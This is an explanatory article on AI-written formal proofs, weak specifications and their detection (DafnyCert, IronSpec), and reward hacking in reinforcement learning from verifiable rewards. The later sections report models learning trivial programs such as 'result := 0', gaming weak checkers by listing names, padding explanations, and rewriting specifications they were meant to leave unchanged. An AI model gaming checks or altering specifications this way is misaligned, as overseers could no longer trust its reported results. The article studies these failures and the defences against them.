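Here run(x) is what the compiled program does in the model when it receives x. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines "safe" as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use. It does not always cause a crash, but attackers can often exploit it. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code and that must be true whenever the program reaches it.

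There are more than 10^150,000,000 strings shorter than 64 MB, so no fuzzer could try them all. A proof can cover them all at once, using the same kind of reasoning as the proof about sorting. Suppose a loop reads the input one byte at a time and compares its position with the length before each read. The proof only has to show that this comparison always happens and that the position is never negative. Every read is then inside the input, whatever its contents or length. In machine code, such conditions refer to registers and memory addresses instead of named variables, so they are harder for a person to follow.

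Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, which EconoTimes calls entry points. The headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines of Rocq. Even the lower figure would average about 750,000 lines per harness and be over 4,000 times the length of CompCert's proof. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, but nobody could review proofs of this length by hand.

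With a trusted checker, people need to read only what the theorems state and assume. Claude wrote both the specifications and the proofs, which Amrollahi and colleagues warn about because a model could make its own task easier. The existing fuzz tests offer some protection, because a reviewer can compare each theorem with the corresponding fuzz harness. The reviewer can also check that the definition of "safe" excludes every error it should.

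### When the proof does not go through

A proof attempt can also expose a bug, because a false statement has no valid proof. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, lists several bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. In one, a counter could fall below zero while a library was decompressing data, which could lead to a write outside the permitted memory.

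In a typical bug of this kind, a program keeps a count of the free space left in a block of memory and subtracts from it with each write. If it subtracts 10 when only 6 bytes are left, the result should be −4, but many counters cannot hold negative numbers and wrap round to a very large positive one. The program then behaves as if it had plenty of space and writes past the end of the block. To prove that every write is safe, Claude would need the invariant that the counter never exceeds the space that is really left. The subtraction breaks this invariant unless something earlier guarantees that the amount subtracted is small enough. If nothing does, the proof fails at that step, which shows where the fault is and which inputs might trigger it.

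A failed proof attempt does not always mean the code has a bug. The invariant may be too weak, or Claude may not have found the right argument, as with the 316 undecided functions in the Lean experiment. An input that makes the real program fail confirms the bug. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof for the repaired version, according to РБК-Украина. The theorem applies only to that version, and anyone running the old one still has the bug.

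Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers are unlikely to reach a case like this because they usually work with much smaller inputs so that they can try more of them. But the theorem would not cover a fault that needed a 70 MB file.

### A program that never crashes can still be wrong

The 239 theorems do not prove that the libraries produce correct output. For example, an image decoder that turned every picture black could satisfy its theorem.

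Ordinary libraries contain many faults of this kind. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent look for them. In property-based testing, a programmer states a general property of the output, and a tool searches for inputs that violate it. The agent found that a function in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a probability distribution that contains only positive ones. A function in another library was supposed to divide a collection into pieces, but kept returning the first piece. Neither fault involves a crash, so both functions could have satisfied a theorem that ruled out only crashes and memory errors.

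Assertions can narrow this gap. If a harness compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, a proof that no assertion fails establishes something about the output. How much it establishes depends on what the programmer asserted. Maaz and colleagues illustrate their method with a sorting test that asserts only that the result is in ascending order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

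Writing a better assertion requires knowing what the program is for. For example, the agent reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The library's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Nobody needs to ask maintainers whether a crash is intended, which is much of the reason Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries at once.

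Some proofs do establish that code produces correct output. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, whose roughly 8,700 lines of C are proved to do what the specification requires on every input. This took years of expert work on the specification. AI-written projects can combine such proofs with others that only rule out run-time errors. Philipp reports that the security software that includes the SSH program with the swapped key fields came with 49,280 proved obligations. These establish correct output for selected cryptographic functions, but only the absence of run-time errors for the rest. Tests with known answers, trials with other software and human review revealed some of the remaining defects.

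Both kinds of result are called "formally verified". Keles, who is optimistic about the technique, complains that people use the phrase for very different things, and says that hearing it does not make him confident that a system is correct.

### The computer in the theorem

The theorems are also limited to a particular kind of program on a modelled computer. РБК-Украина lists the main restrictions, and each leaves out something common in everyday software:

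- The programs are RISC-V machine code. Most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors, which need different machine code, so the proofs do not directly cover the versions that most people run.
- Each program has a single thread, meaning that it carries out one sequence of instructions at a time. Faults that arise when two threads change the same data at once are outside the proofs.
- The programs are statically linked, which means that all the library code they need is in one file. Many programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and those can differ from one computer to another.
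- Linux is a mathematical model. If the real system responds to a request in a way that the model does not allow, the proof may not apply.

Working on machine code has an advantage over the Etcd example, because nobody had to rewrite the library in another language before the proof. A compiler error in the RISC-V version also cannot invalidate the proof, though one could still affect a version for another processor.

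The choice of entry points also limits what the proofs cover. A library may offer hundreds of functions, but a harness calls only some of them, with particular settings. An application that calls other functions or uses other settings may run code that no theorem covers.

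## Specifications that too many programs satisfy

A proof can cover every valid input to a function and still establish very little about what the function returns, because the postcondition may allow many different outputs. For example, an image decoder that turns every picture black can satisfy a no-crash theorem, and a sorter that returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only ascending order.

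Developers have mostly looked for such gaps by reading specifications carefully. Silva and colleagues turned part of this work into a check that a verifier can often settle, which is whether the specification allows more than one output for the same input.

### The set of permitted outputs

For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, the outputs that a specification admits for an input x form the set

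A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

For the list 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification that requires only ascending order admits 1, 2, 3, but also the empty list and 1, 42, 100. The second clause, that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, removes everything except 1, 2, 3. Silva and colleagues use the size of A(x) to define four kinds of specification, where an input is valid if it satisfies P:

| Kind | Definition | Example for sorting |
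|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least one input is valid, and A(x) has exactly one member for every valid input | The output is ascending and a rearrangement of the input |
| Weak | A(x) has more than one member for some valid input | The output is ascending |
| Vacuous | No input is valid | The first clause of the precondition requires an empty list, the second a non-empty one |
| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some valid input | The output is ascending and identical to the input |

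In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the infeasible example to show what goes wrong when a specification is too strict. No program can return a permitted output for 3, 1, 2, so even a correct sorter fails verification. No wrong program can pass either, but the developer of a correct one may spend a long time looking for a fault in the program or the proof.

Weak and vacuous specifications are more dangerous because they let wrong programs pass. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a double-spending fault in a smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) that was in use and had a formal proof. According to Goldweber and colleagues, part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so the proof would have passed even with a faulty program, and manual inspection had missed this.

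The four definitions apply only to programs that always give the same output for the same input, which excludes a program that shuffles cards at random.

### Proving that only one output is possible

Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, tries to produce a certificate for each specification, which is a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. To show that a specification is strong, it writes a harness, a short piece of code around the original program:

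1. The harness takes two copies of an input, which must be equal and satisfy the precondition.
2. It calls the program once on each copy.
3. Its postcondition requires the two outputs to be equal.

This may look pointless, since the program always gives the same output for the same input. But when Dafny reasons about a call, it ignores the code of the called program and uses only its specification. The two outputs could therefore be any two members of A(x), and Dafny has to prove

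∀x, y₁, y₂ ( P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) → y₁ = y₂ )

This formula is true for the sorting specification with both clauses but false with only the first, because y₁ could then be the empty list and y₂ could be 1, 2, 3.

A proof of the formula shows that A(x) never has more than one member. Dafny has also verified that the original program's output for each valid input x is a member of A(x), so A(x) has at least one member and therefore exactly one.

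The method builds on the "equivalence score", which *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced to judge specifications without a reference answer. Its harness calls the program only once and compares the result with an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result is at least a. For the inputs 3 and 5, the function returns 5, but the arbitrary value could be 4. Dafny cannot prove them equal, so the specification does not receive the score.

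However, a proof can fail even when the specification is strong. Silva and colleagues give the example of a program that squares every number in an array. Its specification is strong, but the single-call harness fails because Dafny cannot prove that the arbitrary array existed in memory before the call, and so cannot determine its contents. Calling the program twice avoids this problem. Of the 587 specifications their study found to be strong, the single-call check confirmed 453 and DafnyCert confirmed 515.

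The remaining 72 needed extra proof steps, usually an argument by induction. One of them describes a program that adds each number in a list to the next. The specification fixes the length of the output and the value of every element, which determines the whole list. Dafny did not prove that two such lists must be equal until someone added a few lines spelling out why. These extra lines may not contain "assume" or any other unproved assumption.

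A vacuous specification would also pass the harness, because if no input satisfies P, the formula is true whatever Q is. To catch this, DafnyCert's validator, a separate program that checks every certificate, adds the line "assert false" to the end of the harness and runs Dafny again. Dafny can prove "false" only if the assumptions up to that point contradict each other, so the validator rejects the certificate if the proof succeeds.

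If the proof of "false" fails, the specification may still be vacuous, because the solver can miss a contradiction. Suppose a precondition requires three positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³. No such numbers exist, but an automatic solver would probably not discover this, so the check would accept the specification. Silva and colleagues therefore assume that each specification they certify as strong has at least one valid input. Their input generator found such an input for 3,771 of the 3,910 programs they studied, so they need the assumption for at most 139.

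### Proving that several outputs are possible

To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert needs a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs disagree. It finds them by combining mutants with property-based testing:

1. It generates up to 200 valid inputs, runs the original program on them and records the outputs.
2. It makes mutants of the program and asks Dafny to verify each one against the unchanged specification.
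3. It runs the mutants that pass on the same inputs.
4. If a mutant's output differs from the original's, it writes a certificate with the mutant and the input, and Dafny checks both again.

One of the programs, AddMinimumRungs, takes the heights of a ladder's existing rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and returns the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The precondition requires at least one rung, positive heights in increasing order, and a longest step of at least 1. The postcondition requires only that the result is not negative.

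DafnyCert replaced the whole program with a single instruction that sets the result to 0. Dafny accepted this mutant because 0 is not negative. The certificate's input is a ladder with one rung, at height 463, and a longest step of 1. The climber needs a new rung at every height from 1 to 462, so the original program returns 462, while the mutant returns 0. A(x) contains both numbers and every other non-negative integer, but VeriEquivBench had labelled this specification strong.

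The disagreement is essential, because a mutant can also pass verification by being equivalent to the original. In a function that returns the larger of two numbers, changing "if a ≥ b" to "if a > b" doesn't affect the result, because either number is the right answer when they are equal, so the mutant satisfies even the strictest specification.

Equivalent mutants can lower even a strong specification's mutation score, an older measure that gives the share of mutants the verifier rejects. DafnyCert falls back on this score when it cannot produce a certificate, as happened for 324 specifications. Silva and colleagues later established which of these were strong. Of the 72 strong ones, 61 scored below 100% because equivalent mutants had passed. Another 21 specifications were weak but scored 100% because none of the mutants happened to exploit their gaps.

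Generating valid inputs is often the harder part of the search. A list of random numbers is almost never in increasing order, so nearly all random ladders would violate the precondition of AddMinimumRungs. DafnyCert detects common patterns in the precondition and builds inputs that satisfy them. Without this step, it would have had no inputs for 346 programs.

The person or program that finds the evidence does not have to be trusted, because the validator confirms that the original program and specification are unchanged, looks for unproved assumptions, and has Dafny repeat the proofs and runs. The automatic search left 340 specifications without a certificate. Silva and colleagues completed four by hand and gave the other 336 to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which produced an acceptable certificate for every one at an average cost of $0.27. A mistake in the agent's reasoning could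 have left a specification without a certificate, but only a fault in Dafny or the validator could have led to a wrong certificate being accepted.

### Most benchmark specifications were weak

The 3,910 programs came from two collections, and Dafny had verified all of them:

| Collection | Programs | Certified strong | Certified weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
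| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

DafnyCert certified 91.3% of them automatically. Overall, 85% of the specifications were weak, so a successful proof did not determine the output for most of these programs.

Many of the gaps were large. Silva and colleagues tried every kind of mutation on a random sample from VeriEquivBench that contained 431 weak specifications. For 69% of these, Dafny accepted a program that only returned default values. Almost any example with a known answer would catch this.

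The certificates contradicted the collections' own labels for 638 programs, or 16.3%. In VeriEquivBench, a label applies to a whole file, which may contain several programs of differing quality, so the fairest comparison uses only files with one program. Of the 359 specifications in these files that VeriEquivBench labelled strong, 252 (70.2%) were weak.

The 70.2% is not an error rate for all of VeriEquivBench, which has two specifications for each problem, both written by Claude. Claude wrote the one labelled strong by translating the problem description directly, and the one labelled weak while also having to write code that Dafny could verify. The labels therefore record how Claude produced each specification, and nobody had checked how strong it was. Silva and colleagues also had to leave out 2,612 programs that Dafny could not verify. A postcondition that requires little is easier to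 prove, so this probably removed strong specifications more often than weak ones. Even so, Zeng and colleagues themselves could confirm only about 7% of the specifications labelled strong.

The labels were also wrong in the other direction, as 88 specifications labelled weak in the single-program files turned out to be strong. Two of the researchers compared ten of these with the problem descriptions and agreed that all ten were correct. For five of the ten problems, the supposedly strong version had no postcondition.

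Human judgement was more reliable, but the checks were still necessary. People had labelled the specifications in Dafny-Synthesis one by one. Judging by the certificates, they called 185 of them strong, but 19 of those, about 10%, were weak. Other reviews have found similar problems in specifications that people wrote themselves. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, flagged around 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as requiring too little. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in Dafny-Synthesis, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

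### Where generated specifications go wrong

Models can fail at writing specifications in ways that a verifier catches and in ways that it does not. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained small language models to write specifications for existing Dafny code, and then examined 115 failures by one of them, a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak specification | 60 |
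| Dafny could not verify the program against the specification | 51 |
| Trivial specification, such as a postcondition that only requires "true" | 4 |

The 51 unverifiable specifications are less worrying because Dafny rejects them, whereas the other 64 would often have passed ordinary verification. Trivial specifications were rare, but the model had been rewarded in training for matching or exceeding the strength of a reference specification. A model without such training could produce more of them.

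"Weak" means something different here than it does in DafnyCert. Yan and colleagues compared each specification with a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To pass, the new precondition had to accept every input that the reference accepted, and for those inputs the new postcondition had to imply the reference's. In terms of permitted outputs, the second requirement is

A_new(x) ⊆ A_reference(x)

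If the reference allows a thousand outputs, a new specification that allows the same thousand passes. A specification can also fail without allowing too many outputs. In one example, for code that reads weather data, Claude's reference requires every value, even humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The small model more sensibly required humidity and pressure to be at least 0, but its specification fails the comparison because it excludes a humidity of −5, which the reference accepts. Some of the 60 failures also came from comparison code that Dafny could not parse. The 60 failures therefore show that the model often did not match the reference, but not how many of its specifications would be weak by DafnyCert's definition.

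In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they call vericoding. The best answers from nine models together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They then inspected up to five successful answers for each combination of language and source. In about 9% of these, the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation from another language, so in roughly a quarter of the inspected successes the model had proved something other than what the task's creators wanted.

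The clearest example is a Lean task to sort a list and remove the duplicates. The specification requires the output to be in ascending order. It also requires that a number is in the output exactly when both of these are true:

- The number is in the input.
- It occurs exactly once in the output.

The mistake is in the second condition. If a program leaves out a number, that number is not in the output and does not occur there exactly once. Both sides of "exactly when" are false, so the condition holds. A program can therefore leave out any of the numbers. For an input with six different values, the specification allows 2⁶ = 64 outputs, one for each selection of those values. The model returned the empty list every time and proved that this met the specification. The file included an example with the right answer, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, but in a comment, which Lean ignores.

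This specification looks convincing because it mentions every part of the task. Others in the benchmark have more obvious flaws. The one for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third, fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it. In another case, the original Dafny version used a function for splitting text into lines without defining it. When a model translated the task into Verus, it defined the function to always return the word "dummy" and replaced the check for valid input with "true".

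Bursuc and colleagues point out that these tasks are still valid, though they differ from the intended ones. A model whose program returns the empty list has done what the formal specification requires, and the models in this experiment were not normally given an English description as well. The high success rates show that the models could write programs and proofs, but they are weaker evidence that the programs were useful, because of the faulty specifications.

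### Changing the specification instead of the program

Benchmarks consist of short exercises, often with specifications that a model wrote or translated. Specifications that expert teams write for real systems can also have faults, even though these teams have more time and more reason to get them right. In 2024, Goldweber and colleagues reported ten specification faults in six verified systems, with at least one in each. The systems included an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, a file server, a solver for logical formulas and several blockchain components. According to Silva and colleagues, each of the ten faults allowed an incorrect program to pass verification. An earlier manual study of three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, found two specification faults.

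IronSpec, the tool behind these results, also uses mutation, but it changes the specification and leaves the program alone. Binary search, which finds the position of a value in a sorted array, shows how this works. Zeng and colleagues give an example of a weak postcondition for it:

−1 ≤ index ≤ length of the array

A result of −1 means that the value is absent. Positions start at 0, so the last valid position is one less than the length, and a correct program never returns the length. Changing the second "≤" to "<" makes the specification stricter, but a correct program should still satisfy it. If the original proof also passes with the stricter version, the developer learns that the original specification allows an output that the program never produces, and can decide whether to keep the stricter version.

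This change alone would not repair the specification, which would still allow a program that always returns −1. Mutation gives the developer a place to start looking, and asking why the postcondition never mentions the value to be found makes the larger gap obvious.

Goldweber and colleagues mutated specifications instead of programs for two reasons. Specifications are shorter, so there are fewer possible changes, and it is easier to tell automatically whether one specification is stricter than another. IronSpec can discard looser versions, because any program that meets the original also meets them. The researchers expected that mutating programs would produce many more false alarms for people to sort through.

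DafnyCert avoids one kind of false alarm by running each mutant and ignoring those that behave like the original, so it can prove that a specification is weak without asking anyone. A surviving mutation in IronSpec is only a hint. But DafnyCert needs a program that Dafny can both verify and run, while two of IronSpec's other techniques work before anyone has written the program. One flags outputs that the specification does not relate to the input. The other lets the developer write small proofs about particular cases, for example that the specification for sorting does not accept 1, 42, 100 as the result for 1, 6, 7, 2.

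None of these techniques gives a rate for real software. The ten faults in six systems show that expert review misses some, but Goldweber and colleagues did not choose the systems at random. Silva and colleagues warn that their programs are small and self-contained, and that industrial code would be harder to certify.

### More than one right answer

A weak specification can be acceptable. Suppose a program has to find the number 5 in the array 2, 5, 5, 9. Positions 1 and 2 are both correct, and a specification that accepts any position containing a 5 is weak by definition. Requiring the first such position would make it strong, but would also rule out many ordinary binary searches, which return whichever 5 they reach first. Similarly, a route planner may find two routes tied for shortest, and most users would accept either.

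Goldweber and colleagues note that developers often keep specifications abstract so that different programs can meet them. Developers can then replace a slow program with a faster one without rewriting the specification. But a mutation can also reveal a difference between the specification and the program that isn't a fault.

Silva and colleagues accept that a certificate of weakness proves a specification falls short only if the task has a single right answer for every input. They certified 85% of specifications as weak, but some of these may allow several outputs for a good reason, such as when two routes are equally short, and they do not report how many. The result for default values suggests that such cases are a minority, at least in VeriEquivBench, because a program that returns 0 or an empty list for every input is rarely a reasonable alternative.

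Conversely, a certificate of strength does not show that a specification matches the task. If the postcondition of AddMinimumRungs required the result to equal 0, the specification would be strong, since A(x) would contain only the number 0. DafnyCert would certify it with the useless mutant as the program, and the correct program would fail verification. Something similar happened once in Dafny-Synthesis, where DafnyCert certified as strong a specification that people had labelled weak. The certificate was correct, since the specification allowed only one output for each input. But that output was not the one the task description called for, so the human label was closer to the truth about the task.

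A strong specification can also cover very few inputs. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, their model wrote a specification for a program that divides 100 by a whole number x and rounds the result to a whole number. The postcondition specifies the exact result. The precondition rightly excludes x = 0, but it also requires x to divide 100 without a remainder. Only 18 whole numbers do, including negative ones. The program correctly returns 33 for x = 3, but the specification does not cover that input, and Dafny would reject any verified program that called it with that input.

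## What models learn when a checker's verdict is the reward

A weak specification can do more damage when the checker's verdicts also train the model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several programs for the same task and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. This repeats over many tasks, and nobody has to grade the programs by hand.

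A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each program with the others written for the same task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task with a weak specification. Seven are serious attempts that fail verification, and one returns 0 and passes. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The program that returns 0 has an advantage of about +2.6, and each serious attempt has about −0.4. The update therefore makes programs that return 0 more likely and serious attempts less likely.

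*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the quantity that training maximizes as the probability that the checker accepts a response. This is the sum of two parts:

Pr(accepted) = Pr(accepted and correct) + Pr(accepted but wrong)

A correct program and a wrong program that passes the checker earn the same reward, so training can make either more common. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a flawed specification, because a wrong program that satisfies it earns the full reward every time the model writes it.

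### A packing problem with the answer 0

Tan saw this happen while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on programming problems from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark. Each problem came with an English description and a Dafny specification. Tan used 618 problems for training and held out another 265. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it against the unchanged specification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

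The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which the thesis reports as 2.2% and 58.1%. These are not quite pass rates, because the reward includes partial credit for compiling. If every unverified program compiled, an average of 0.581 would mean that about 53% of the programs passed.

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems, logged at regular points during training. The programs had become short and changed little between those points. One problem, Cowbell Packing, takes two whole numbers and a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. The model's whole program was "result := 0". DafnyCert had used the same trick to prove that a specification was weak, but here the model learned it during training.

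Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The specification contained a helper function that calculates ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model wrote code that only called the helper. For a farm of 5 by 4, this returns 12, the correct area.

Tan counts both as specification hacking, but only the first program is wrong. The second gives the required answer for every valid input, and its specification is strong. It calls an existing function, which is good practice in ordinary software. The flaw is in the exercise, which was meant to make the model work out the calculation but supplied it. Training on such exercises teaches a model to look for the answer in the specification.

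Tan's checks against cheating covered only programs that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip part of the proof. The two programs did neither and earned the full reward. They show how a model can earn reward without solving the task, but Tan inspected only five of the 265 problems, so we can't tell how much of the 58.1% was earned this way.

### Better exercises, lower scores

Tan's main fix was to remove bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Tan kept 1,149 of them. The source of the original training problems lost the most, with only 196 of its 677 tasks kept. Some flawed specifications probably remain, because a language model did the rating and Tan deliberately tolerated small leaks of the solution.

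On the filtered tasks, the same 7B model's average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filter had removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, so the lower scores do not measure how much the model had previously gained from bad specifications.

Harder tasks also give GRPO less to work with. If all the programs in a group get the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. When each of K programs passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

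1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 1% pass rate, the chance that at least one of eight programs passes is only about 8%. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more accurate but harder to learn from.

The next experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and gave it up to four attempts at each task, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. Tan also introduced a penalty of −0.5 for altering the specification or bypassing the proof. In the first experiment, programs that did either had earned 0, the same as programs that did not compile. The penalty would not have affected "result := 0", which neither alters the specification nor bypasses the proof.

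The larger model solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks within four attempts before training and 31.1% by the end. The thesis presents the final result as an improvement from 9.7%, but that figure is the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt, including partial credit. The error messages seem to have contributed little directly, since 87 of the 90 successes in the held-out logs came on the first attempt. Tan acknowledges that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

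### A shortcut that spreads during training

To test whether a weak checker causes shortcuts, an experiment has to change the checker and nothing else. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logic program that states a general rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

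The weaker of the two checkers runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle and compares its labels with the correct ones. A program that only lists the eastbound trains by name passes this check, much like the "compiler" that Codex built from a table of stored outputs. The stricter checker first renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the names in it no longer exist.

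Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the weaker checker and the other by the stricter one. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale up to 10. When the weaker checker provided the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weaker checker's score kept rising and the stricter one's levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points at the end. When the stricter checker provided the reward, the gap stayed close to zero. They did only one run with each checker, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

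Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models. GPT-5-nano used the shortcut on 368 of them and GPT-5 on only 4, while GPT-4o and the other models without RLVR never did. They conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models with RLVR never used the shortcut. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, used it 13 times and had more of the same training than Olmo-3 32B.

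### Wrong programs that earn rewards but do not spread

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied ordinary test suites and found much less harm. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or only the extra ones as the reward. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward and had fixed the main analysis in advance.

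The average reward during training was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. Yet on 292 held-out exercises, scored with extra tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set as acceptable. Both groups of models improved during training.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests accepted failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training. Some of these programs were correct, because the extra tests contain mistakes, such as rejecting correct code or supplying invalid inputs. After auditing all 2,821 cases, Zhang confirmed that 47.57% of the programs were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%.

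These wrong programs influenced the training signal. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. But the model doesn't seem to have learned a new way to exploit the tests. Untrained models already made most of its characteristic errors. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, no two of the 55 wrong programs were the same, and a search of the accepted programs found no signs of deliberate hacking.

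Because the errors existed before training, Zhang could predict where they would earn rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs wrongly accepted during training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Developers can therefore repair tests like these before training, starting with the worst.

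Two other small models showed the same general pattern, and runs of 800 steps also showed no growth, although a modest rise in one of the models could have gone unnoticed. The models all had about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Which checker errors do the most harm

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of faulty checker on one task. An access-control policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to name the features that determined a given decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a computer can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

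This gives every explanation a true score. It combines precision, the share of the named features that matter, with recall, the share of the needed features that the explanation names. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps, using either the true score or one of seven faulty versions as the reward. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two scores for one reward, they come from separate runs:

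| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| True score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |
| Similar features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Only the decision has to be right | 0.714 |
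| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Named features are sufficient for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last reward depends only on whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. Naming extra features never lowers it, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation named eight features when only three mattered. If the three were among the eight, recall was perfect but precision was 3/8, for a combined score of about 0.55, while the faulty checker would give full marks. In the first run, that checker's average score on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

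Checking only the decision failed because the model almost always stated the right one, so the explanations in a group received identical rewards and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A missing rule did little harm because the checker still usually scored the better of two explanations higher, and this kind of training depends more on the ranking within a group than on the exact scores.

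Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring, before training, how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency checker did so about 21% of the time. At the same rate of ranking errors, checkers that tended to overrate explanations did more damage than checkers that underrated them.

The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software and settings, including a second model. Training on the faulty reward always produced a lower true score than training on the true score, and the difference was clear in seven cases. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

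### Why the results differ

The faulty reward overstated performance in all three studies, but only Zhang found that the problem stayed the same size during training. Zhang's runs were long enough to show growth, since Arunkumar and colleagues saw padding within 150 steps. Zhang's models were smaller, which may have mattered, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with a weak checker on medical questions, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points at all three model sizes tested.

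More likely, some faults reward the same habit on every task. Listing names solves any of the train puzzles, and naming more features helps with any access decision. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ between exercises, so a mistake that gets past three tests in one exercise is unlikely to help with another. Tan's tasks are somewhere in between, since returning 0 works whenever the specification asks only for a non-negative number, but not otherwise.

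If this is right, the share of weak specifications in a training set matters less than whether the same trick satisfies many of them. This is a prediction, because none of the three studies trained a model to satisfy formal specifications. It suggests a high risk for VeriEquivBench, where programs that only return default values satisfied most of the weak specifications sampled.

### Scoring an honest failure above a dishonest pass

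A model can also weaken the specification itself. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on the model's size, failed an integrity audit at the start of training on Dafny tasks. They usually failed because the model had rewritten a specification it was supposed to leave alone.

Their audit extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original. Changes to layout or comments are allowed, but any weakened, strengthened, added or missing clause fails. A second check looks for unproved assumptions. The audit can overrule the verifier, as the scores show:

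| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest attempt | 0 to 1 |
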